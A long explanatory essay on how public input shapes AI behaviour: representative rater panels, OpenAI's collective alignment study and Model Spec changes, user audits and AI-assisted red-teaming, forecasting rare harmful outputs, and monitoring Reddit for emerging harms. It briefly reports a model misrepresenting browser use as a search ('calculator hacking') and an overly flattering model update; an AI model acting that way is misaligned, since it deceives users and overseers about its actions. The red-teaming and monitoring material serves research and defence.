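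The researchers borrowed sortition, which is random selection with quotas, from citizens' assemblies. Their raters came from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people scored answers from several models and gave details about themselves. PRISM provided 1,394 raters and 57,750 usable comparisons. The researchers set quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could satisfy all seven had 145 members. An algorithm then set up a lottery over the possible panels that made the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

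Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. For the "hard panel", they drew one panel and trained only on its members' comparisons. For the "soft panel", they kept every rater with a chance of selection and weighted each person by that chance, so someone with a 30% chance counted three times as much as someone with a 10% chance. Let πᵢ be rater i's chance of selection, Lᵢ the average training error on that rater's comparisons and k the panel size of 145. Training on the soft panel then minimises:

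(1/k) × Σ πᵢLᵢ

The same expression gives the average error over all the panels the lottery could have drawn, so using the soft panel amounts to training on every possible panel at once.

To compare the models, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write 40 questions for each of the 75 public principles, then rank the models' answers to each of the 3,000 questions five times. The hard-panel model beat a model trained on all the raters without weighting in 61.8% of comparisons, while the soft-panel model beat it in only 52.0%. The order was the same at all three model sizes, and the advantage grew with size.

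Representativeness alone cannot easily explain these figures, because the two methods aim at the same target on average, yet one produced a clear improvement and the other almost none. The researchers drew only one panel for their main result, and it may have been a lucky one. The panel's set of comparisons was also much smaller, so training repeated each one about ten times as often. To check whether this had simply changed the model more, Sana and colleagues retrained with fewer steps. The ranking stayed the same, with slightly smaller gaps.

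Although the panel matched American demographics, only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, and most of the others were in Britain and elsewhere. A retired Methodist in Leeds may fill the same quotas for age and religion as one in Alabama but have quite different views about what a chatbot should do. The scores also depend on how GPT-5.2 interprets the public's principles, since no human judge took part. The study is therefore promising evidence that the choice of raters matters, though it gives only a weak indication of how much.

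### Comparing people's choices with the Model Spec

People who agree on a principle can disagree about what it requires, so it makes sense to ask them about particular model answers as well. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study that did this with roughly 1,000 participants, about a third of whom lived in the United States. The other 18 countries averaged fewer than 40 participants each, too few to establish what people in any one of them want. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

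OpenAI chose requests for which people might reasonably disagree about the best response. Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment* includes a sample prompt that asks for a "steamy novella" about honeymooners in Santorini and permits explicit language. Participants saw four responses to each prompt. OpenAI had generated three to reflect different realistic opinions about how to answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Participants ranked the four, explained their ranking, scored some ready-made criteria and wrote criteria of their own. Each person did this for 5 to 20 prompts.

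The participants did not read the Model Spec, so OpenAI compared their views with it by building a "Model Spec Ranker", a model that ranked the same four responses according to the Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, its rankings and the participants' agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lowest on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

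The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds. If it counts how often people and the ranker ranked a pair of responses in the same order, random rankings would already agree about half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranker was already trained on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Its rankings may have matched people's partly because of that training. A different model could interpret the same text differently, and OpenAI says an objective reading isn't feasible because the Spec leaves so much open to interpretation.

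OpenAI then tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed amendments. In the first, which was automated, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements and suggested new wording. The ranker applied the amended Spec to the responses, and OpenAI kept the proposals that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported those changes.

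The researcher noticed things the automated method missed. They inferred from one conversation that participants would want the chatbot to recognise an indirect sign that a user was suicidal. But people cannot read explanations from a million participants, so a larger study would have to rely more on automation. OpenAI worries that this could make the process less legitimate, because the automated steps are harder for people to interpret.

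### What OpenAI adopted and refused

OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally. It distinguished clarifications, which make the wording fit an existing principle, from changes to the principles themselves. It also said it would be less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. Reviewers considered whether a more permissive rule could enable large-scale manipulation, whether the model could reliably work out a user's intentions, and whether the change was practical.

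OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) quotes one adopted change. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content". The new one allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, including a particular politician, party or campaign. Both versions prohibit exploiting the characteristics of an individual or demographic group to manipulate them. Under the new wording, a user who asks for a speech in favour of a named candidate should clearly get one if the speech is for the general public.

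OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals that had considerable support:

- **Tailored political content.** Many participants wanted the model to produce more of it. OpenAI refused because of the risk of individualised political targeting on a large scale.
- **Erotica for consenting adults.** A large share of participants supported allowing it. OpenAI said this fitted what it already intended, but postponed the change until it had done more research and product work on how to deploy it responsibly.

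LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of all three decisions. The refusal on political targeting matches a separate rule for users in OpenAI's campaigning guidance, which prohibits individualised or segmented campaign messages for distribution, even if a human reviews them first.

The refusal on political targeting is easy to defend. A participant who sees one letter to one voter has no particular reason to object, but the danger comes from someone sending a million different letters. Those letters also affect voters who never used the chatbot. OpenAI says its study measured individual preferences on specific prompts and did not necessarily account for such wider effects.

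Still, the change OpenAI adopted clarified a rule it already had, and OpenAI refused to relax a rule that many participants wanted relaxed. A company that always treated public input this way would make its rules clearer without changing their substance.

### What participants did not get to decide

Both companies' procedures asked people to judge one thing at a time. Suppose 80% of participants agree that a chatbot should respect an adult's choices, and 80% agree that it should discourage dangerous behaviour, so at least 60% agree with both. If a user asks for help with a ten-day fast, the two rules conflict, and the votes don't show which should take priority. Training or a later drafting decision settles the conflict. OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in its study, and gives the example of people judging erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on the chatbot.

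Researchers could ask participants about the conflict directly. They might show them the drawbacks of each option, such as how many harmless requests a stricter rule would block, and give them time to discuss the options. This would take much longer than ranking four responses, so the same budget would pay for fewer participants. That seems worthwhile for a few disputed rules, but not for the whole Spec.

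Researchers also decided what people could give opinions on. OpenAI selected every prompt and supplied every response. Participants in the Anthropic project had more freedom because they could write their own statements, and Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that their 21 starting statements materially affected the result. But the researchers still chose the cut-off, merged overlapping ideas and decided what counted as relevant. They list these decisions as possible threats to the claim that the constitution represents the public's views. They also published the votes and the code, so anyone can try a different cut-off.

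Both procedures also look for agreement, which leaves the developer to decide divisive questions, where public input would be most valuable. The consensus score favours statements that nearly everyone accepts, and OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared. Developers could instead offer several sets of defaults for people with different values, which OpenAI mentions as possible future work. That could suit a dispute about tone or erotica, but not one about political targeting.

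OpenAI did not show participants its final proposals either, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant. Someone might rank a blunt answer first because it is short, and a researcher might conclude that she wants blunter answers. This looks like the easiest weakness in these studies to fix. Researchers could show people the proposed rule, with examples of how it would change the chatbot's responses, and ask whether that is what they wanted. OpenAI says that finding out what participants meant would require going back to people in this way.

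Better questions and a final check would improve the public input, but neither would satisfy the legitimacy argument, because Anthropic and OpenAI could still ignore the results.

### Public input in current behaviour specifications

OpenAI acknowledges public input into its rules, but mostly in separate announcements. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) attributes a major update partly to external feedback and reports that pilot studies with around 1,000 people directly informed some of the changes. The August study followed. In March 2026, OpenAI said that it was investing in collective alignment as a way to keep people in control of how AI behaves.

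The specification itself is vaguer. The overview in the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) promises continuous updates "based on feedback and lessons from serving users across the world" and commits the company to the principle that humanity should control how AI behaviour is shaped. It doesn't mention the August survey or identify any rule that came from it. A reader who wonders why the Spec treats political content as it does would have to know about the survey and look up the announcement.

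OpenAI has placed its Model Spec in the public domain, so anyone may copy it or publish a rival version. Outsiders can compare editions to see what changed, but they can't tell whether the change came from a survey, a complaint or an employee's suggestion. A short note beside each amended rule could record who asked for the change, how much support it had and which alternatives the company rejected.

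Even a fully documented rule would describe only how OpenAI intends its models to behave. In March 2026, OpenAI released a small set of test scenarios designed to cover as much of the Spec as possible, which it uses to find where its models depart from the text. Critics can also use them to check whether a rule that came from the public affects the chatbot's answers.

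## Users as testers of AI systems

A company that writes its own test scenarios can only cover situations its staff have thought of, and users run into others. In a user audit, people without AI expertise probe a system for harmful behaviour and report what they find. Some audits start when someone happens to notice something odd in a product they use every day, and others start when researchers or companies recruit people to look for problems.

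### How a user audit runs

Suppose a woman asks an AI shopping assistant to recommend a laptop for editing video and mentions that she is a grandmother. The assistant suggests a basic laptop that would edit video poorly. She suspects it made an assumption about her age, but it may recommend the same laptop to everyone, or it may have reacted to something else in her message.

To find out, she sends the request again in pairs, mentioning that she is a grandmother in one version and leaving it out of the other. A chatbot's answers to the same request vary, so a single pair proves very little. Suppose she sends ten pairs, and the "grandmother" version gets the cheaper laptop in eight of them. If both versions were equally likely to get the cheaper laptop, the "grandmother" version would still get it in eight or more of the ten pairs about 5.5% of the time.

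She then asks other people to try it. If a friend also gets eight out of ten, the combined 16 out of 20 would happen by luck only about 0.6% of the time. Comparing results also guards against false alarms. If 100 users each test a different hunch and every hunch is wrong, about five will still get eight out of ten or better, and those five are the most likely to tell others. Finally, she reports the problem, with her examples, to the developer or to someone who can put pressure on the developer.

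*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve strategies for probing a shopping assistant, including this kind of paired test. Another is to build a false claim about a product into a question and see whether the assistant corrects it, and a third is to start with harmless requests and escalate gradually.

### From accidental discoveries to organised audits

Shen and colleagues (2021) studied "everyday algorithm auditing", in which ordinary users discover a product's harmful behaviour while using it. According to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), they documented many cases in which users came together and exposed problems that company teams and other expert auditors had missed. These cases show that users can find such problems, but not how often they do, because nobody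 writes up the problems that users fail to notice.

Companies and researchers then began to organise this testing. In 2021 Twitter ran an "algorithmic bias bounty", inviting the public to look for bias in the algorithm that cropped images on its site. The idea came from computer security, where companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws.

Lam and colleagues (2022) built IndieLabel, a website where ordinary people could audit Perspective API, a widely used tool that scores how toxic a piece of text is. One person can't read and rate thousands of comments, so each user rates a small number, and IndieLabel predicts how she would rate the rest from the ratings of people with similar views. She can then look for groups of comments on which Perspective's scores differ from her predicted ratings. The predictions may be wrong, so she still has to read some of those comments before claiming that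 Perspective is at fault.

In 2025, Deng and colleagues described WeAudit, a system for auditing image generators. Users explore prompts, inspect the images, reflect on possible harms and write reports, which other users can discuss and check. WeAudit also gives beginners worked examples and lets them see what others have tried.

### What users found that experts had missed

According to Stanford's account of the IndieLabel study, lay users found the same problems with Perspective API that technical experts had already discovered, as well as biases that nobody had flagged before. The overlap with the experts' findings is fairly good evidence that the users were not just complaining at random. But the new problems may have been new only because no expert had looked for them.

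The evidence from WeAudit is less direct. Park and colleagues report that during a field study lasting several weeks, its users found subtle failures that had otherwise gone unnoticed, and that AI practitioners considered the reports useful enough to act on. Other audits by users and communities have found image generators stereotyping non-Western cultures and representing disabled people poorly. It makes sense that people from those groups would notice these problems, since they know what a correct picture looks like.

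A British team led from Glasgow asked people to audit systems that make predictions about patients and children. The University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026) describes workshops with 17 patient representatives, teachers and parents. Some were potential end users and others were affected parties. They examined two applications:

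- SPARRA, which NHS Scotland uses to predict which patients are likely to need hospital treatment in the next year.
- The School Attachment Monitor, a prototype that analyses the speech of children aged five to nine to help psychologists understand their bonds with the people who look after them.

Participants found it easy to identify potential problems. They also wanted to record benefits, although the researchers had initially asked only about risks and harms. They felt constrained by having to pass or fail each aspect of a system and suggested a third option for effects that fit neither.

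The participants found it much harder to decide how to measure an effect. A patient might worry, for example, that doctors will treat her differently once SPARRA gives her a high risk score. To measure that, someone has to decide which patients to compare her with and what counts as different treatment. The participants responded well to step-by-step prompts and examples of measures others had used.

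Eva Fringi, one of the researchers, said that participants sometimes raised issues the developers did not seem to have considered. This was her impression, not a comparison with the developers' own list of concerns. *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and Johnston, 2026) reports that participants named effects missing from existing classifications of AI risks and harms. This claim is firmer because anyone can check it against the published classifications, but a developer may still know about a problem that no general list includes.

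Users sometimes raise concerns that an expert could not have detected as faults. *Beyond Bias Detection*, a study of community oversight of government AI, found that community auditors identified conflicts between values as well as technical flaws. For instance, even if a city's fraud detection software is accurate, residents might object that it targets people who claim small benefits and ignores large tax debts.

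None of these studies gave the same system to a group of users and a group of experts and counted the faults each found. Whichever group found more, such a comparison would help estimate how many faults both had missed. Suppose users find 40 faults and experts find 50, with 20 appearing on both lists. Experts caught half of the faults that users found, so if the two groups search independently, experts probably caught about half of all the faults. That suggests a total of 100, of which the groups have found 70 between them and missed 30. The true total would be higher if both groups mostly find the obvious faults, and lower if users tend to find the faults that experts miss.

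### Sharing the work with an AI

Even a large group of users can try only a tiny fraction of the things people might say to a chatbot. Another AI can generate test messages much faster, but it may miss harms that depend on who is asking and why. Park and colleagues therefore tested a way to divide the work between users and AI.

In one study, 71 students from a single course at a US university looked for failures in a shopping assistant that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5. Most had never tried to make an AI system fail. Each student worked alone for 12 minutes and with AI help for 12 minutes, and about half did the assisted session first. In the assisted session, one AI agent suggested messages to send, a second flagged possible failures in the conversation, and a third drafted the report. Students could change or reject anything the agents produced.

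| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that exposed a failure | 11 of 248 (4.4%) | 51 of 310 (16.5%) |
| Average number of strategies each student tried | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Failures that students rated high or critical, as a share of all messages | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

In about 14 hours of combined testing without help, the students found a failure roughly every 77 minutes, compared with about every 17 minutes with help. But 35 of the 71 students found nothing in either session. These results may understate how well lay testers can do, because people who have used a product for months know things about it that a tester can't learn in 12 minutes. The students were also playing invented shoppers, so most had no personal experience of the problem they were testing for.

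The improvement may also be smaller than it appears. The students decided which messages had exposed a failure, and in the assisted session they did so after seeing an AI's assessment. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the success rate could have risen because students interpreted the answers differently. They suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which session each came from.

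The AI appears to have influenced the students' judgement. It flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted exchanges, and students recorded the same type of failure as the AI in 264 of those. Yet they counted only 51 messages as successful, so the matching labels can't always mean that the student agreed a failure had happened. The reports are clearer evidence, because students submitted 150 of the 160 AI drafts unchanged. One student said that when working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

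The suggested messages seem to have helped more. Even the messages that students wrote themselves succeeded more often in the assisted session (12.9%) than without help (4.4%). The students may have learned from the suggestions, although the AI's verdicts could also have raised this figure. Six students said the suggestions also narrowed their thinking, and one began writing in the AI's style.

Without AI help, the students as a group still tried every strategy at least once, but four strategies drew three or fewer students each. The AI helped mainly by getting more people to try each strategy.

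It would be sensible for the AI to suggest messages but hide its verdict until the tester has recorded her own. Using an AI from a different developer would also help. The helpers and the shopping assistant in this experiment both ran on a Gemini model, and a model may miss faults that it shares with the model it is testing. Practitioners who reviewed the results raised this concern about AI auditors in general.

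### What a developer can do with a report

A user who writes "your assistant is sexist" may be right, but an engineer can't do much with the message. Writing a better report is tedious, and Park and colleagues note that testers sometimes leave out valid findings as a result. The 16-word reports in their experiment suggest that most people won't supply much detail unless prompted.

The researchers also interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems for e-commerce companies. The practitioners wanted to be able to repeat a successful test after changing the system, to see whether the change had worked. A report that allows this turns one user's discovery into a permanent test. To be repeatable, it needs to include:

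- the exact messages in order, along with anything else the system knew about the user;
- the version of the system, or at least the date;
- the number of attempts, including those that exposed nothing;
- the reason the answer is harmful, and to whom;
- any parts of the test or report that an AI wrote.

Attempts that do not produce a bad answer are easy to forget, but they are needed to judge how often the problem occurs. Six bad answers in eight attempts suggest a different problem from six in 8,000. The report from the woman testing the laptop recommendations would be misleading if she sent only the eight pairs that supported her suspicion.

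The practitioners disagreed about which failures to look at first. One started with the most common type, while another put severity before frequency. A third said her team would escalate privacy, fairness and policy problems however rare they were. A report should therefore state a failure's frequency and severity separately rather than combine them into a single score.

Users can't be expected to diagnose the cause of the failures they find. One practitioner wanted to know whether the failures came from the model or from a missing filter around it, but only the company can find that out. A user's guess about the cause helps her decide what to test next, but her examples are still useful if the guess is wrong.

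### Who does the testing, and what it costs them

Most companies that involve outsiders don't ask them to look for harm. In a survey of AI practitioners, *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) found that the most common ways of involving outsiders were trying out prototypes (42%) and usability testing (41%), which checks whether people can operate a product. Typical end users took part far more often than non-users affected by the system. Although 32% of respondents said their system affected non-users, only 11% had involved them.

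User audits can also depend on a few committed employees. All 12 practitioners interviewed for the 2022 study of industry practice had tried involving users in audits, and three had done so on their own initiative, hoping the results would persuade colleagues to fix fairness problems. Such a project could easily end when the employee who started it leaves.

Most of the studies are small, and their participants are unusual. Larger events aren't necessarily more representative. More than 2,000 people attacked chatbots from Meta, Google, OpenAI and others at the DEF CON hacking conference, but people who attend a hacking conference aren't typical users. Testers' backgrounds and expectations partly determine what they find. When young people audited generative AI, race and gender biases were among those they identified most often. Recruiting more people like them might not uncover a problem that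 mainly affects older users.

The Eticas Foundation, a non-profit that audits algorithms, argues that user audits and bounties put too much burden on individuals. Many people lack the technical knowledge to investigate what happened to them and build a case. Those with little access to digital technology may not be able to take part, even if an AI system helps decide whether they receive benefits. Partnering with community organisations could help, because someone experienced could collect the evidence while the affected person explains what happened.

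Testing can also be distressing. Testers may have to read hateful or violent answers, and sometimes invent harmful requests to see how the system responds. An AI can suggest the requests instead, but testers still have to read the answers. Organisers ought to let people choose which kinds of harm they test for and stop whenever they want, even if this means leaving the testing of some harms to paid professionals.

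Much of this work is unpaid. Even bounties pay only when a tester finds a problem, so someone can search carefully for a week and earn nothing because the system worked. Paying testers for their time would be fairer and give them less reason to exaggerate, but it would also make audits more expensive, which is presumably why companies like bounties.

### Systems that behave differently for each user

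Comparing examples works only if two people can see the same behaviour. Many chatbots now adapt to what they have stored about a user, so two users can get different answers to the same question from the same model. If a friend can't reproduce the grandmother's laptop result, it may have been luck, or the assistant may have been responding to months of her earlier conversations.

Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that existing audits are poorly suited to personalized generative AI. Testers usually start a fresh conversation with no history, so they never see how the system behaves once it has adapted to a user. Audits also tend to look for harm to broad groups, as if all members of a group would object to the same things. And they usually take place once, although both the system and the user keep changing. A user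 might at first enjoy recommendations for food from her own culture, then find them reductive when the chatbot suggests little else.

Cha argues that having a chatbot learn what upsets each person and stop doing it would place more work on people whose views differ from the system's defaults. They would meet harmful answers repeatedly before the system adapted, while people the defaults suit would have little to correct. They might also have to reveal more about themselves, such as their religion or a disability, to get answers that others receive without disclosing anything. Even then, the system might replace one stereotype with another.

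Cha presents no new data, so it is unclear how many harms ordinary audits miss in this way. Audits can catch some harms. One study that Cha cites found that GPT was more likely to recommend *Black Panther* to people with names associated with Black people, and *Little Women* to people with names associated with women. Researchers can find patterns like that by changing a name and comparing the answers. They could also create accounts with identical histories except for one detail. But an invented history is a poor substitute for a year of someone's real conversations, and asking users to share those for testing would create a privacy problem.

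Cha proposes letting users flag a harmful answer during the conversation and, if they want to, explain why. The flag would change how the system treats them from then on. Users could also see descriptions of harm that others in their community had written and adopt, edit or reject them. They wouldn't have to explain everything from scratch, and members of the same group could still disagree.

This would help only with harms that people recognise, the only kind Cha sets out to address. A private flag might improve one person's experience without showing the developer that thousands of others have the same complaint. The shared descriptions could reveal this pattern, but only if people trust the company enough to use them. Cha expects that many people from marginalised communities won't, and would prefer those communities to govern the systems themselves.

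## How use at scale reveals rare and unforeseen behaviour

Some failures are so rare that no group of testers is likely to encounter them, and others appear only after people have used a system for months. Developers usually learn about both from ordinary use of a released product. Iterative deployment is meant to make that learning systematic.

Before a company revises a system based on how people used the last release, it has to interpret what it observed, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose users give a chatbot's answers about tax far more thumbs-down ratings in April than in March. The latest update may have made the answers worse, or April may be when people with complicated questions file their returns. If the company compares answers to similar questions from both months and finds a new error, it can correct it. It then has to check whether the error is gone in the next release and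 whether the fix caused another.

The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes OpenAI's reasons for learning from systems in use. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, to arrive in a single leap, and it withheld its early model GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and argues that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It also wants to give society time to adapt and to let people benefit from AI. The safety argument depends on the steps being small, because experience with one system gives little warning of dangerous abilities that only its successor has.

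A company can follow the same steps without a public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that works on one task for a long time. The company saw failures that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, wrote new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

### Why tests miss rare failures

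Suppose a chatbot fails badly in one conversation in 100,000. If testers draw conversations at random from the kind people really have, and each has the same probability p of failing, the chance that n tests expose at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Random conversations | Chance of at least one failure | Expected number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3% | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
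| 300,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 100 million | Practically certain | 1,000 |

If an AI system goes badly wrong in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, a team that runs 3,000 tests will probably see no failures, but about 1,000 of the next 100 million conversations will still go wrong. When n random tests show no failures, the team can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 tests, that limit is 1 in 1,000, which would still allow up to 100,000 failures in 100 million conversations.

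Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of requests, while models in public use process billions a day. They try to forecast from the smaller number what will happen at the larger one. A model's answers vary, so a request that it refuses once may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. The researchers estimate this chance for each test request, then look at how the highest chance grows as the number of requests increases. In their model of this growth, the logarithm of the highest chance, which is negative, moves closer to zero by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

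For example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests succeeds 1 time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and the most dangerous of 1,000 succeeds 1 time in 1,000 (10⁻³). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in requests, the most dangerous of 10,000 would succeed about 1 time in 180 (10^−2.25), and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 1 time in 50 (10^−1.69).

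Jones and colleagues tested this method on Claude models with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how dangerous the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be, and came within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. They underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, which is worse than overestimating it because it gives a developer false confidence. The method also requires testers to know which harmful answer they are looking for, so it can forecast a rare failure but not an unforeseen one.

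Expert testers do much better than the table suggests when they can imagine the failure, because they don't pick conversations at random. OpenAI has specialists try its models on real tasks from their own fields. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice half the time when someone asks about a certain pair of medicines, and one conversation in 50,000 is about that pair. The overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000, but a pharmacist who thinks of the pair and asks three times has an 87.5% chance of seeing the failure. If the failure instead occurs when someone switches languages halfway through a very long conversation, specialists have no particular reason to try it, but it will come up in ordinary use by millions of people.

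### Ratings, complaints, conversations and posts

A developer can learn from the 1,000 failures only if some of them leave a record. Ordinary use produces four main kinds of signal, and each misses different failures.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of answers | Whether users prefer one version to another | Errors users don't notice, and the reason for a low rating |
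| Complaints to the company | What happened, including consequences outside the chat | People who give up or don't know where to complain |
| Automated analysis of conversations | How often a known behaviour occurs, even if users overlook it | What people do after they close the chat |
| Public posts | Problems nobody at the company thought to look for | Private, embarrassing or dull problems |

Public posts can also come from people who are not the company's customers. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, point out that a product's logs cover its users' behaviour but leave out harm to third parties, worries about how companies handle data, and the steps people take outside the product to protect themselves.

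Automated analysis comes closest to measuring how often a behaviour occurs. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a version using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI cuts off a past conversation after one of the user's messages and has a new model write the next answer. Another model then checks that answer for misbehaviour. The share of bad answers is a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave, which the company can compare with real conversations after release.

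*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) compares the method with OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the new method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the older tests in 7 of 13. For GPT-5.4, though, assuming that every rate would stay the same did about as well overall, because many rates barely moved. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the rate in real use was 35.2.

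Even 1.3 million conversations are too few to reveal the rarest failures. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues set a higher threshold, about 3 in 100,000, for detecting a kind of misbehaviour nobody had identified before. OpenAI therefore still uses adversarial testing to look for rarer dangers. The sample also excludes business customers, temporary chats, chats with attached files and anyone who doesn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so it probably leaves out the people who worry most about privacy.

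### Detecting the rise in emotional use

Outsiders can't run that analysis without the conversations, but they can read public forums. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* tests whether posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum could have revealed a change in how people used the chatbot before the change became widely known. Dai and colleagues analysed posts written by 89,346 people between December 2022 and November 2025, once with hindsight and once as if the posts were arriving day by day.

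For the analysis with hindsight, the researchers turned each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that describes each item with a few recurring features, to find 128 features in the posts, with at most four for any one post. A language model named each feature, for example "using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy". The researchers discarded 42 features that were vague, very rare or about image generation and product releases. They had the language model label the posts with the remaining 86 and calculated the share of each day's posts that had each label.

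Posts about therapy or emotional support grew from 0.7% of forum posts in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about feeling attached to the chatbot grew from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Only 364 posts had both labels, out of 2,253 about therapy and 2,926 about attachment.

To find when the change happened, Dai and colleagues fitted each trend with a line that could bend only on the dates of 12 major OpenAI releases. They repeated this on 100 random resamplings of the posts and accepted a bend if it appeared in at least half of them. Both trends bent upwards on 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. This is good evidence that the rise began around then, but not that GPT-4o caused it. The method could place a bend only on a release date, and OpenAI had added memory of past conversations to ChatGPT the month before. The researchers make no formal causal claim.

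The day-by-day analysis uses a method called PuLSE, short for Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation. It begins with 64 features from the forum's first 16 weeks, then runs two kinds of check as new posts arrive:

- **Do the features still describe the posts?** If the error becomes more than 5% worse than it was at the start, PuLSE learns a new set of features from all the posts so far. This happened three times, in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025.
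- **Is a chosen topic growing?** If its frequency rises more than 5% above its past average, PuLSE raises an alert.

Both checks have to allow for chance. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate is fine if someone runs it once, but running it on 100 independent days when nothing has changed gives a 99.4% chance of at least one false alarm. PuLSE instead uses "anytime-valid" tests, which limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

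A standard way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets each day that the topic has grown, at odds that would be fair if it had not. If the topic is not growing, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches £10 is at most 1 in 10. Raising an alert at £10 therefore keeps the chance of ever raising a false alert to at most 10%, the limit Dai and colleagues chose.

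The earliest alert for therapy came on 29 October 2024, five and a half months after GPT-4o launched and about six months before an update that made the model unusually flattering caused a public controversy.

The result is impressive, but the researchers already knew what to look for. They picked the therapy feature by hand, and somebody watching the forum in 2024 would have had to pick it without knowing what would happen later. A feature for gratitude towards ChatGPT would have raised an alert at about the same time, and it isn't obvious that this would have worried anyone. The quality of the features also mattered. The March 2023 set included a therapy feature that never raised an alert, probably because it was too weak or didn't capture what later posts were like.

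The concern was already known by October 2024. OpenAI's August 2024 report on GPT-4o had discussed emotional reliance as a possible problem, and newspapers were starting to cover people's use of chatbots as therapists. The alert would have added evidence that this use was growing, which personal stories in the press could not show.

The posts also give some idea of how much emotional use mattered to people. In the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, Dai and colleagues counted 1,332 posts complaining about the new model, the loss of the old one or missing conversations. At least 406 (30.5%) involved therapy or attachment. Upset users are more likely to post, but a company that looked only at the share of messages involving emotional use, about 2%, would have badly underestimated the reaction.

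### A list of harms built from Reddit posts

PuLSE follows topics that somebody chose to watch. Rowe and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, instead tried to find out which harms people describe and compare them with an expert list. They collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They then used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite to pick out 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI or distress about it.

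Gemini then extracted short descriptions of the problems in these posts and merged the duplicates, which left about 43,000 descriptions. The researchers kept the 20,000 that covered the most posts and had Gemini sort them into 12 categories and 47 subcategories. They didn't give Gemini an existing list to start from, although its training data may well have included published ones.

Two researchers compared the result with the MIT AI Risk Repository, an expert taxonomy with 24 categories.

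| Coverage by the Reddit list | Expert categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 13 | Unfair discrimination; fraud and scams; overreliance on AI |
| Partial | 8 | Cyberattacks and weapons, of which the Reddit list has only cyberattacks |
| None | 3 | Concentration of power; environmental harm; the welfare and rights of AI systems |

People on Reddit write about topics that the list covers only partly or not at all, but too rarely for those topics to get their own subcategories. This limits a method meant to catch emerging harms, since a new harm is usually rare at first. More than 70% of the posts described harm to the person writing, and few people can trace a harm like the concentration of power to a bad experience with a particular product.

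The Reddit list covers everyday problems in more detail than the expert taxonomy. The taxonomy has one category for privacy, while the Reddit list separates leaks of personal information, leaks of business data, training on people's data without consent, and surveillance. This distinction is useful because a company would fix a leak between two users' accounts differently from an opt-out setting that keeps resetting itself. The Reddit list also includes harms that the taxonomy lacks, such as extra work for employees whose managers adopt AI too early, and grief when a company withdraws an AI companion.

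The grief posts show how quickly this kind of monitoring can work, whereas an expert taxonomy can take months or years to revise. There were about 8,500 posts, and their number jumped within days both when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 and when it retired the model permanently in February 2026.

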